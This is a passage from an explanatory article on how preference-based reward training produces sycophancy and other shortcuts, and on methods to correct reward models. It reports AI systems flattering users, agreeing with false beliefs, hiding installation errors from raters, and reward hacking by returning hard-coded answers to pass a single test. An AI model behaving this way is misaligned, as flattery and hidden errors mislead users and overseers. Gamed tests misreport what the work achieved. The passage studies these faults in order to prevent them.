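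The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users. The test also measured side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on those clicks will do well on a test that counts them. The simulated robots' reward models passed their held-out tests for a similar reason.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,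 OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Whether the model misread the approval

If users do approve of agreement, a learner that attributes their approval to agreement is correct, and the mistake is using that approval as the reward. The A/B results suggest this explanation. So does OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback, because people can like an answer today that serves them badly later. But users are often right, in which case agreeing with them is also accurate, so a learner could mistake approval of accuracy for approval of agreement.

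Suppose users are right in 80% of conversations, each pair contains one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees, and raters always choose the accurate one. A reward model that can't check the facts does best by predicting that raters prefer agreement 80% of the time, which requires a score gap of 1.39 points. It then scores agreement higher even when the user is wrong, although no rater approved a false claim. This is ordinary reward misidentification, with agreement as the spurious feature. To distinguish it from a real preference for agreement, researchers have to look at raters' choices when the user is wrong.

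In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of which features of an answer predict people's choices. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' choices published by the AI company Anthropic, and had GPT-4 judge which answer in each pair had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness or assertiveness. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

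With other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The regression doesn't distinguish between agreement with true beliefs and agreement with false ones.

A second experiment tested only false beliefs, using 266 common misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues generated persuasive answers that endorsed each misconception and used a reward model to select the best of 4,096 attempts. They compared these with truthful answers that either just corrected the user or also explained the error. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, but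 for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes probably reflect difficulty recognising the truth more than a desire for agreement. More votes from equally uninformed people would not remove that error.

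*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three data sets. An AI grader rated how much each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In an earlier check, the grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer validated the user more, minus the percentage in which it validated the user less.

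| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All graded pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every data set. Chatbot Arena's voters seem to reward agreement with invalid moral claims, so a reward model that learned this from their votes would have learned their preference correctly. Community Alignment's annotators, who came from five countries, slightly preferred less validation when the claims were invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on these annotators' choices could still learn to favour agreement from the valid claims. That model would have misidentified what the annotators preferred.

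Users' real preference for agreement seems to explain GPT-4o's behavior better than misidentification does, because the users who tried the model liked it. Misidentification may have added to the effect. OpenAI could check this by comparing users' clicks with the model's reward in conversations where the users were wrong.

Memory may also have mattered. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The models had no further training, so the increase did not come from a change in what they had learned to credit.

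### How training amplifies a slight preference

A data set with only a weak preference for agreement can still produce a model that agrees most of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the condition for this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They analyse the policy that maximises the RLHF objective given earlier, average score − c × KL. Under this policy, the probability of each answer is exactly its starting probability times exp(score / c), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

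Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the probability that the starting policy agrees with it. Let M₁ be the average of exp(score / c) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and M₀ the same average over its correcting answers. After training, the probability of agreement is

p × M₁ / (p × M₁ + (1 − p) × M₀)

This is greater than p exactly when M₁ is greater than M₀. If c is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and the condition reduces to agreeing answers having the higher average score.

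For a worked example, suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a well-fitted reward model scores the agreeing answer higher by log(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.2 points. If all agreeing answers score 0.2, all correcting answers score 0, and the starting policy agrees 20% of the time, training has these effects:

| Weight on the KL penalty, c | Agreement with the false belief after training |
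|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

Training optimizes the policy for a high score, not for matching how often raters prefer agreement, so a small but consistent advantage for agreement can decide nearly every answer when the KL penalty is weak. The result also depends on how often the starting policy agrees. If it agreed in only 0.1% of answers, training with c = 0.1 would raise this to about 0.7%.

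A few high-scoring answers can reverse the outcome. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while one in ten corrections scores 5 and the rest score 0. Agreeing answers have the higher average score, 1 against 0.5, and with c = 10 their share rises from 20% to 21%. With c = 1, the policy concentrates on the corrections that score 5, and the share of agreeing answers falls to 4%. Similarly, a few high-scoring flattering answers could cause a reward to increase flattery even if it favours correction on average.

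Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = c × log(M₁ / M₀), or 0 if this is negative

In the worked example, the penalty is 0.2 points for every value of c, which exactly cancels the raters' bias and keeps agreement at 20%. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, the one this penalty produces is closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary RLHF. However, the penalty doesn't reduce agreement below the original 20%. It also requires a program that can detect agreement and identify false beliefs. If that program makes mistakes, the policy may learn to exploit them, for example by implying agreement without stating it. Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty but did not train a model with it.

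They tested whether existing reward models favour agreement. For each of several thousand prompts with a mistaken or doubtful user, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then used a reward model to select the best of several answers from another language model. Sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

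The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so the reward models may partly have rewarded an encouraging style. The models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, best-of-n selection with Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy, reducing some forms of it. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

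Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so preference training was not the only source. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families at different stages of training. Models trained only on bulk text seldom abandoned a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with later training did. That later training begins with example answers, which may introduce the behavior before preference training amplifies it.

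Shapira and colleagues attribute sycophancy to people's preferences rather than to a failure of reward modelling. Their theory largely rules out the second explanation by assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any score. Under those assumptions, a reward model can't confuse agreement with accuracy, though real reward models can.

They also take their results as support for feedback from written rules or AI judges, but an AI judge can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose grading criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with criteria that played down those values. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

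Shapira and colleagues further suggest that bias should be strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief. ChatGPT's feedback buttons collect ratings this way. If Shapira and colleagues are right, having other people rate the same answers would reduce the bias, though Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers show that independent raters can also be misled.

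### Separating what data can measure from what people prefer

Sharma and colleagues chose their 23 features in advance, so they could find only preferences they had thought to look for. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) derives its features from the data. It distinguishes measurable preferences, which concern features that differ between the two answers in a pair, from expressed preferences, which concern features that predict the person's choice.

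Their method has three steps.

1. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input with only a few active features at a time, learns to reconstruct these differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results match the feature's activity.
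3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

The first two steps don't use people's choices, so developers can check what their pairs can measure before paying anyone to judge them.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven data sets. The features predicted choices better than chance, with an average improvement 67% as large as a trained reward model's. They also checked the features against reasons that annotators had written for 5,000 choices. At least one active feature matched the reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

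Two of the data sets gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values, yet they measure different things. PRISM's answers came from many language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to discuss a subject. Community Alignment's came from one model that researchers had asked for answers with diverse values, so they differ more in content. (Community Alignment's annotators thus judged replies to their own prompts but showed little bias towards agreement, which counts somewhat against Shapira and colleagues' suggestion.)

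People's preferences also conflict between data sets. Informality and jokes help an answer on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF and PRISM. Reddit users prefer a critical stance that stresses harms, while Community Alignment's annotators prefer optimism without criticism. Mixing such data sets is common and may give a reward model contradictory evidence about the same feature.

The strongest preference in the data from LMArena, another name for Chatbot Arena, was against refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest, they found answers that rightly refused toxic requests, often paired with answers that complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

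The researchers swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained reward models on the modified data. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% without swapping to 46.2% with 1,000 swaps. The paper reports this difference of 37 percentage points as a 37% safety gain. Accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics, did not change significantly. Guessing would score 25%, so the original reward model had learned to prefer unsafe answers, and the corrected one was still wrong more than half the time. The experiment did not test whether a chatbot trained on the corrected reward would be safer.

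Swapping labels makes sense here because the reward model had understood the voters correctly and the researchers wanted to overrule them.

Another result from Community Alignment needs a different fix. Answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could wrongly learn that people dislike the subject. Adding prompts for which sustainability matters would teach it when people want the subject discussed, whereas swapping the labels would teach it to reward irrelevant remarks about sustainability.

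Movva and colleagues removed as many questions with objectively correct answers as they could, partly because their numerical representations of text are unlikely to capture correctness. The features therefore can't show whether people prefer sycophantic responses that agree with a factual error. They also can't show what causes a preference, since a feature may only be correlated with what people were actually judging.

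### Approval depends on what the rater can see

People can only approve or disapprove of what they notice. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced Christiano and colleagues' method, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to have a grip. The evaluators approved of what looked like a grasp, and the reward model correctly learned to predict that approval. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

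Some properties never appear in a video. The standard rewards for several of the robot tasks included a penalty for large motor forces, which Christiano and colleagues removed because a person watching the robot can't see those forces. In Movva and colleagues' terms, the clips could differ in motor force, but people could not express a preference about it through their choices.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of raters who see only part of what happens. In its first example, an assistant installs software while the rater sees only a log, and the assistant can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −9, and not trying 0. If installation succeeds half the time, an attempt is worth 0.5 points on average when errors are visible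 and −1.5 when they are hidden.

After a hidden failure, the software doesn't appear in the log, so the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid an error or never tried. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that it hid an error, the log seems worth −0.9 points. Attempts in which the assistant hides any errors then seem to average (6 − 0.9) / 2, or 2.55 points, compared with 0.5 for open attempts, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors. RLHF would stop doing so only if the rater put the chance of a hidden error above about 56%.

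Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy makes its work look better by increasing how much the rater overestimates it. In their second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant asks for a detailed log. A suspicious rater takes silence to mean that the assistant did nothing, so the assistant learns to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. They call this overjustification, meaning that the policy reduces how much the rater underestimates its work but does worse work as a result.

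They prove that at least one of these faults occurs whenever RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one because the rater sees only part of what happened. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. It also assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more would not help.

A learner can do better if it accounts for what the rater believes. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. In four versions of the two examples, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the adjusted method found it in three, once by luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so the learner can't tell from the rater's choices how much worse, if at all, the rater would consider a success when the assistant was ready to hide them. With real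 people, developers would also have to estimate what each person believes, but Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes in this estimate do little harm when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity.

ChatGPT's users are in a similar position when the model searches the web, because they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing everything it read. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements like these with a few expensive ones from people who can see everything. Raters could also question the model about what they can't see, but this helps only if developers can make it answer truthfully.

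## Reward models trained on edited answers and on feature-level feedback

Even when raters see everything and choose for the right reasons, a reward model may not learn those reasons from their choices. Developers can make the reasons clearer by editing the answers. A counterfactual pair consists of two outputs edited to differ in one chosen attribute, so that only this attribute can explain the label. Bharadwaj and colleagues used edited pairs to test reward models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses them for training, in a method called Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling). Movva and colleagues swapped labels to overrule unsafe votes, whereas Crome keeps people's choices and adds pairs meant to show what those choices depended on.

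### How Crome makes its training pairs

1. A language model reads a question and its answers and lists the attributes that should decide which answer is better, such as accuracy or relevance. Srivastava and colleagues mainly used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.
2. The language model rewrites answers to raise or lower one attribute at a time, changing as little else as possible. In each pair of original and rewrite, the version with more of the attribute counts as the preferred one.
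3. The researchers attach pairs of answers, both original and edited, to an unrelated question and label them as ties. In these neutral pairs neither answer helps with the new question, so any remaining difference between them should earn nothing.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and the researchers keep the ones it gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. They train a new reward model on the original pairs and the new pairs they kept.

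Suppose someone asks when the Suez Canal opened and prefers a long, polite, correct answer to a short, wrong one. Crome could turn this pair into three more:

| Question | First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the Suez Canal open? | "Good question! After ten years of work, the canal opened in 1869." | "1896." | First preferred (original pair) |
| When did the Suez Canal open? | "Good question! After ten years of work, the canal opened in 1869." | "Good question! After ten years of work, the canal opened in 1896." | First preferred |
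| When did the Suez Canal open? | "1869." | "1896." | First preferred |
| How do I keep bread fresh? | "Good question! After ten years of work, the canal opened in 1869." | "1896." | Tie |

Accuracy, length and politeness could each explain the preference in the original pair, but only accuracy can explain it in the two edited pairs. The last pair still differs in length and politeness, but the tie means neither should raise the score.

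For a tie, training reduces −½ [log σ(Δr) + log σ(−Δr)], which is lowest when both answers have the same score. In the reward model with two features from the earlier examples, each weight then changes by

Δwᵢ = η (0.5 − σ(Δr)) dᵢ

This is the earlier update with 0.5 as the outcome instead of 1. Take the model in which length had overshadowed accuracy, with a weight of 0.3 on accuracy and 0.9 on length. With η = 0.1, one pair of each type has these effects:

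| Pair | Difference in accuracy | Difference in length | Change in accuracy's weight | Change in length's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | +0.005 | +0.014 |
| Edited | 1 | 0 | +0.043 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 3 | 0 | −0.131 |

The original pair barely changes the model's weights because the model already predicts it. The edited pair presents accuracy, the true cue, without length, so accuracy gains weight that length had blocked it from gaining. The neutral pair resembles Kamin's trials in which the noise, the spurious cue, came without a shock. If training continues with all three, the weight on accuracy keeps growing, the error on the original pairs keeps shrinking, and the weight on length falls towards zero.

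Real edits don't isolate a single feature this cleanly. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and training on the edited pair then teaches the reward model to favor length to some extent. Srivastava and colleagues therefore also attach their edited pairs to unrelated questions, where the longer, clearer version ties with the original. Training on these ties offsets the preference for length. It does the same for any other difference that remains between the two answers, so nobody has to identify length as a problem beforehand.

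### What Crome improved

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other questions. They tested all three on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one is known to be better, and on reWordBench, which alters such pairs without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. The table shows accuracy for Bradley-Terry reward models built on Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, averaged over three training runs.

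| | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training source | 74.60% | 74.75% | 74.00% |
| RewardBench, average | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 58.85% | 69.15% | 65.83% |
| RewardBench, safety | 69.30% | 73.13% | 84.05% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 91.17% | 94.35% | 95.70% |
| reWordBench | 61.48% | 65.69% | 69.81% |

Crome did slightly worse than the others on held-out pairs and better on altered ones. A model that stops using a spurious feature should show this pattern. Most of Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench comes from safety, and it did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions. The gains were larger for a second type of reward model, which reads both answers together and chooses one. With this type, Crome scored 87.84% on RewardBench and RRM scored 82.54%.

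Crome was less accurate when trained on edited pairs alone than in any version that also included neutral pairs, which are labeled as ties. Besides using unrelated questions, Srivastava and colleagues tried two other ways of making ties. One ties an answer with a paraphrase of it. The other rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content but not its style, then ties the rewrite with the preferred answer. Unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench, while matching the content gave the best result on reWordBench.

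That difference may expose a weakness of using unrelated questions. In a model with only two weights, a tie on a question about bread lowers the reward for length on every question. A network with many layers could instead learn to ignore length when both answers are off topic but still reward it in relevant answers. Ties with matched content rule this out because both answers address the question. But they depend on the language model matching the content exactly, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that it does so only approximately.

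Crome also assumes that the list of attributes is right. If the language model lists politeness, the edits will teach the reward model to score polite answers higher, regardless of what people wanted. The 2026 abstract of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* acknowledges that the attributes may only be ones the language model "deems to be" causally relevant. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) found that low-quality lists of criteria mislead reward models. The reward model may also fail to credit a feature that people do value but the list omits, because a tie discourages it from doing so.

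When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with a weaker language model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, the pair-reading version of Crome fell from 87.84% to 85.15% on RewardBench and from 72.71% to 67.90% on reWordBench, but it still beat RRM on both. They also prove that the number of examples needed depends mainly on the number of true attributes and only logarithmically on the number of spurious ones. The proof assumes perfect edits and spurious features that don't change when a true attribute does.

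### Edits as a test during training

An edited answer can also show which training pairs a reward model ranks correctly for the wrong reason. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules to strip surface features from the preferred answer. They remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition, and replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. They shorten the answer only if it is much longer than the rejected one. For mathematics and code, the edits must preserve every number.

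At each training step, the current reward model scores the original and edited versions. Let s be the average change in the preferred answer's lead, plus a penalty if the edit makes the model prefer the rejected answer. The pair's weight in training is

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Suppose a long answer leads by 1 point, but by only 0.4 points after the rules trim it. Then s is 0.6, and the pair has 40% of its usual influence. If trimming had left the lead unchanged, the pair would have kept its full influence.

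In conditioning terms, DynaCF lowers the learning rate on trials where a spurious cue seems to be responsible for the expectation. It adds no trials that separate the cues, so it has to rely on those already in the data. The rule about shortening may help, because pairs in which the shorter answer won never lose weight for length sensitivity. They therefore gain influence relative to the other pairs, much as they would if developers balanced the data.

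Liu and colleagues used DynaCF to train reward models built on Qwen3 language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers, DynaCF raised average accuracy from 69.0% to 73.1% for the smaller model and from 72.2% to 74.2% for the larger. On the benchmark's hardest pairs, where the wrong answer has the more impressive style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% and from 49.8% to 54.4%, respectively. Guessing would score 50%, so DynaCF removed a harmful preference for style but left the models close to guessing on these pairs.

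The weights must be recalculated as the reward model changes during training. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, RM-Bench accuracy fell to 66.4%, lower than with ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned which surface features to rely on, so the edits' effects on its scores do little to predict its later mistakes. Recalculating the weights throughout training requires about 12% more computation.

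Liu and colleagues also trained directly on the edited answers, as additional preferred answers. Average accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4%, or to 73.8% when those pairs were given more weight. This seems to conflict with Crome's results, but Crome uses different pairs. It compares an answer with an edited version of itself, which isolates one attribute. Liu and colleagues compared the edited answer with the original rejected answer, so the two still differed in many ways, and the reward model could learn to score answers on any of those differences.

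### Penalising shortcuts that developers can name

If developers can measure a spurious feature, they can penalise a reward model for following it and need no edits at all. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this for several features together in a method called PRISM, which has no connection with the PRISM data set. A program measures each answer's length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates its sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. Training then reduces

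−log σ(Δr − aK) + b × (sum of squared correlations between the reward and each feature)

*K* measures how similar the two answers are in these features, from near 0 for very different answers to 1 for identical ones. Subtracting it makes the reward model less sure of pairs whose features match, so it learns slightly more from pairs in which the measured features can't explain the choice. The effect is small because *a* never exceeds 0.1. When one of two matched answers leads by 1 point, the error rises only from 0.27 to 0.29. The second term acts directly on the correlations and probably has a larger effect.

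PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.0% for the best rival method. On RM-Bench it averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the next model. But it scored 46.9% on the hardest pairs, again worse than guessing. Ye and colleagues report that PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on this benchmark.

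A correlation of zero isn't always the right target. PRISM treats the helpfulness rating as a shortcut, though people presumably want helpful answers. The penalty also uses correlations across a batch of different prompts, which can hide a bias among answers to the same prompt, as Lamparth and colleagues found for length.

### Separating features inside the network

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to remove spurious features without naming or editing them. Their method, CausalRM, converts the language model's last internal state into two lists of numbers. The score depends only on the first list, which has 128 numbers. The second has 512 and is supposed to hold everything irrelevant to the reward.

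The system is trained so that the first list predicts people's choices and the two lists together contain enough information to reconstruct the original state. A penalty limits how much information each list can hold. A small additional network, the adversary, is trained to predict people's choices from the second list, while the rest of the system is trained to make those predictions fail.

To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped solutions to mathematics problems by length and compared the groups' average rewards. All the solutions were correct, so length should have made no difference. The standard deviation of the group averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for a penalty called MMD, two methods that explicitly correct for length. The other reward models tended to score long solutions lower, the opposite of the usual bias in conversation.

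In the sycophancy test, the spurious feature was the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", which was added to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. The reward models were then tested on pairs where the phrase was equally common in both. An ordinary reward model's accuracy was 59.2%, 11.4 points lower than without the phrase. CausalRM's was 70.6%, a loss of 1.7 points. This is a good test of resistance to a stock phrase, but it gives little evidence about agreement with a user's false beliefs, which is harder to separate from a good answer.

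It isn't obvious why CausalRM should work. If length predicts people's choices, the adversary can use it, so training should push length out of the second list. The two lists together must preserve the original state, so length should end up in the first list, where it affects the reward. The limit on information may prevent this. Removing the limit reduced accuracy in the test with the planted phrase to 46.0%, whereas removing the adversary reduced it only to 67.3%. Yang and colleagues prove that the first list can recover the true features, but the proof assumes data from several settings in which the spurious features behave differently. Preference data that never separate the true and spurious features would not meet this condition.

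CausalRM also still responds to correctness. Changing a solution's final answer from right to wrong lowered CausalRM's reward in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for an ordinary reward model.

### Results with a policy

Liu and colleagues tested DynaCF only on reward-model benchmarks. The other methods have some evidence about what happens when a policy uses their scores.

Srivastava and colleagues used Crome for best-of-n selection. Gemma-2-9B-IT answered 2,985 prompts, and GPT-4 compared the answers that different reward models picked. With 4 answers to choose from, Crome's choice beat an ordinary reward model's in 28% of comparisons and lost in 14%. With 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. The rest were ties.

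The results on harmful requests were less encouraging. With 2 answers to choose from, the selected answer was harmful 32.2% of the time with Crome and 32.8% with the ordinary reward model. With 32 answers, the figures were 39.4% and 42.1%. Srivastava and colleagues point out that Crome's advantage grew, but choosing from more answers made the results less safe with both models. Crome had therefore not removed whatever led reward models to favour harmful answers.

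Ye and colleagues used PRISM to choose the best of 8 answers and to label pairs for DPO training. Both resulting policies gave answers of moderate length and won more comparisons with GPT-4 than policies based on an ordinary reward model.

CausalRM has had the most demanding test. Yang and colleagues used PPO to train policies on rewards from CausalRM and from three other reward models, then checked the policies' final answers to mathematics problems.

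| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out preference pairs | Policy's accuracy on problems like those in training | Policy's accuracy on other problem sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM, which limits information but uses a single list, predicted preferences almost as well as the ordinary reward model. But the policy trained with it became far worse than the starting model, often cutting solutions short and omitting the final answer in the required format. Accuracy on preference pairs barely reflected this decline, so DynaCF's benchmark gains are weak evidence about the policies it would produce.

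In conversation, a judge model preferred the CausalRM policy in 54.8% of comparisons and the ordinary reward model's policy in 12.1%. Two other judge models also favoured CausalRM overall.

### Asking people which features mattered

All these methods have to infer why a person preferred one answer, but Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask the person directly. Their main task uses pictures of mushrooms with six features, such as colour, shape and weight. A person says which of two mushrooms is better overall, then which is better on each feature, and describes in words what mattered. The reward model learns from the overall choice and the feature choices, with equal weight on each.

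The learner can also infer from the description what did not matter. If someone prefers a light green mushroom to a heavy brown one because of its colour, the learner infers that weight was irrelevant and adds a pair in which a heavy green mushroom beats a light brown one. If only one of six features mattered and the mushrooms differ in all six, swapping the other five in every combination turns one judgement into 32 pairs. For each irrelevant feature, the preferred mushroom has one value in 16 pairs and the opposite value in the other 16. The data set is then balanced, as in the earlier example of accuracy and length.

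The inference can be wrong. A person may care about weight but not mention it because the colours settled this choice. Peng and colleagues reduce the risk by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, without assuming weight never matters.

With simulated judges, the full method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning to reach an accurate reward, especially when only one feature mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task where people had described their preferences in their own words and GPT-4 extracted the relevant features. Peng and colleagues show the reduction in learning curves but don't report how many labels were saved.

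To measure how much effort this feedback takes, Peng and colleagues gave 36 people 30 pairs of mushrooms each. Twelve people only chose between mushrooms, 12 also compared features, and 12 did both and described what mattered. The second group took longer than the first and reported more difficulty and frustration. The third group showed no significant increase in any of these, and Peng and colleagues conclude that descriptions are a natural way to give feedback. But the third group did all the same work as the second and also wrote descriptions, so it is odd that it showed no such increase. Groups of 12 may be too small to measure the added effort.

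The participants were also given a formula for how tasty each feature made a mushroom, which people judging real answers don't have. Swapping features is also harder in text, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, because people can't exchange the tone of two answers as cleanly as the weight of two mushrooms. The researchers tested how well the learned reward identified the best option but did not train a policy on it.

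### Criteria, sentences and steps

Feedback can also be more specific without asking for reasons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2026) replaces a single overall rating with a list of criteria for each prompt, and a language model checks answers against them. Policies trained on these rewards outscored policies trained on a language model's overall rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Separate criteria prevent a fluent style from raising the whole score if the judge model can assess each criterion without being influenced by style.

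In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had people mark which passages of an answer were irrelevant or false and what information was missing. They trained a separate reward model for each type of error and used all of them in PPO, giving some rewards after each sentence instead of at the end of the answer. Because each label gives the location and type of an error, a false sentence can lose reward without lowering the score of the accurate sentences around it. The resulting policies did better than policies trained on overall preferences in both automatic and human evaluations.

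In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared labels for each step of a mathematics solution with labels for its final answer. A solution can reach the right answer through a mistake, and a label based only on the answer then rewards the mistake. When choosing among 1,860 solutions to each problem, the reward model trained on step labels picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final-answer labels. The researchers did not train a policy on the rewards.

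The improvement required people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, whereas a program can check final answers with almost no human effort. Lightman and colleagues estimated that about 2.6 times fewer labels would give the same benefit if people mainly labeled solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The reward model's prediction errors are largest on these solutions, so each label corrects more.

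## Training prompts that account for an unwanted behaviour

Developers can improve training data with edited answers and step labels, but they can also keep flawed data and change the instructions that go with it. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it as a general habit.

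Two research groups published the method under the same title in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The examples stood in for answers that a flawed reward would favour. In one test, every example was a reward hack, an answer that earns the reward without doing the intended task. One problem asked for a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor and gave a single test, that the function should return 2 for the input 10. The example solution returned 2 for every number.

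The added instruction asked for code that would pass the given test and fail on other inputs. When tested without this instruction, the models hacked less often and solved more problems than models trained on the same examples with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions, the model even solved more problems than before training, although the training examples included no honest solutions. It had probably learned to write valid code and follow the prompt. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, worked much less well.

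### Ambiance and review scores

In the experiment closest to cue competition, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. The test reviews reversed this link, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

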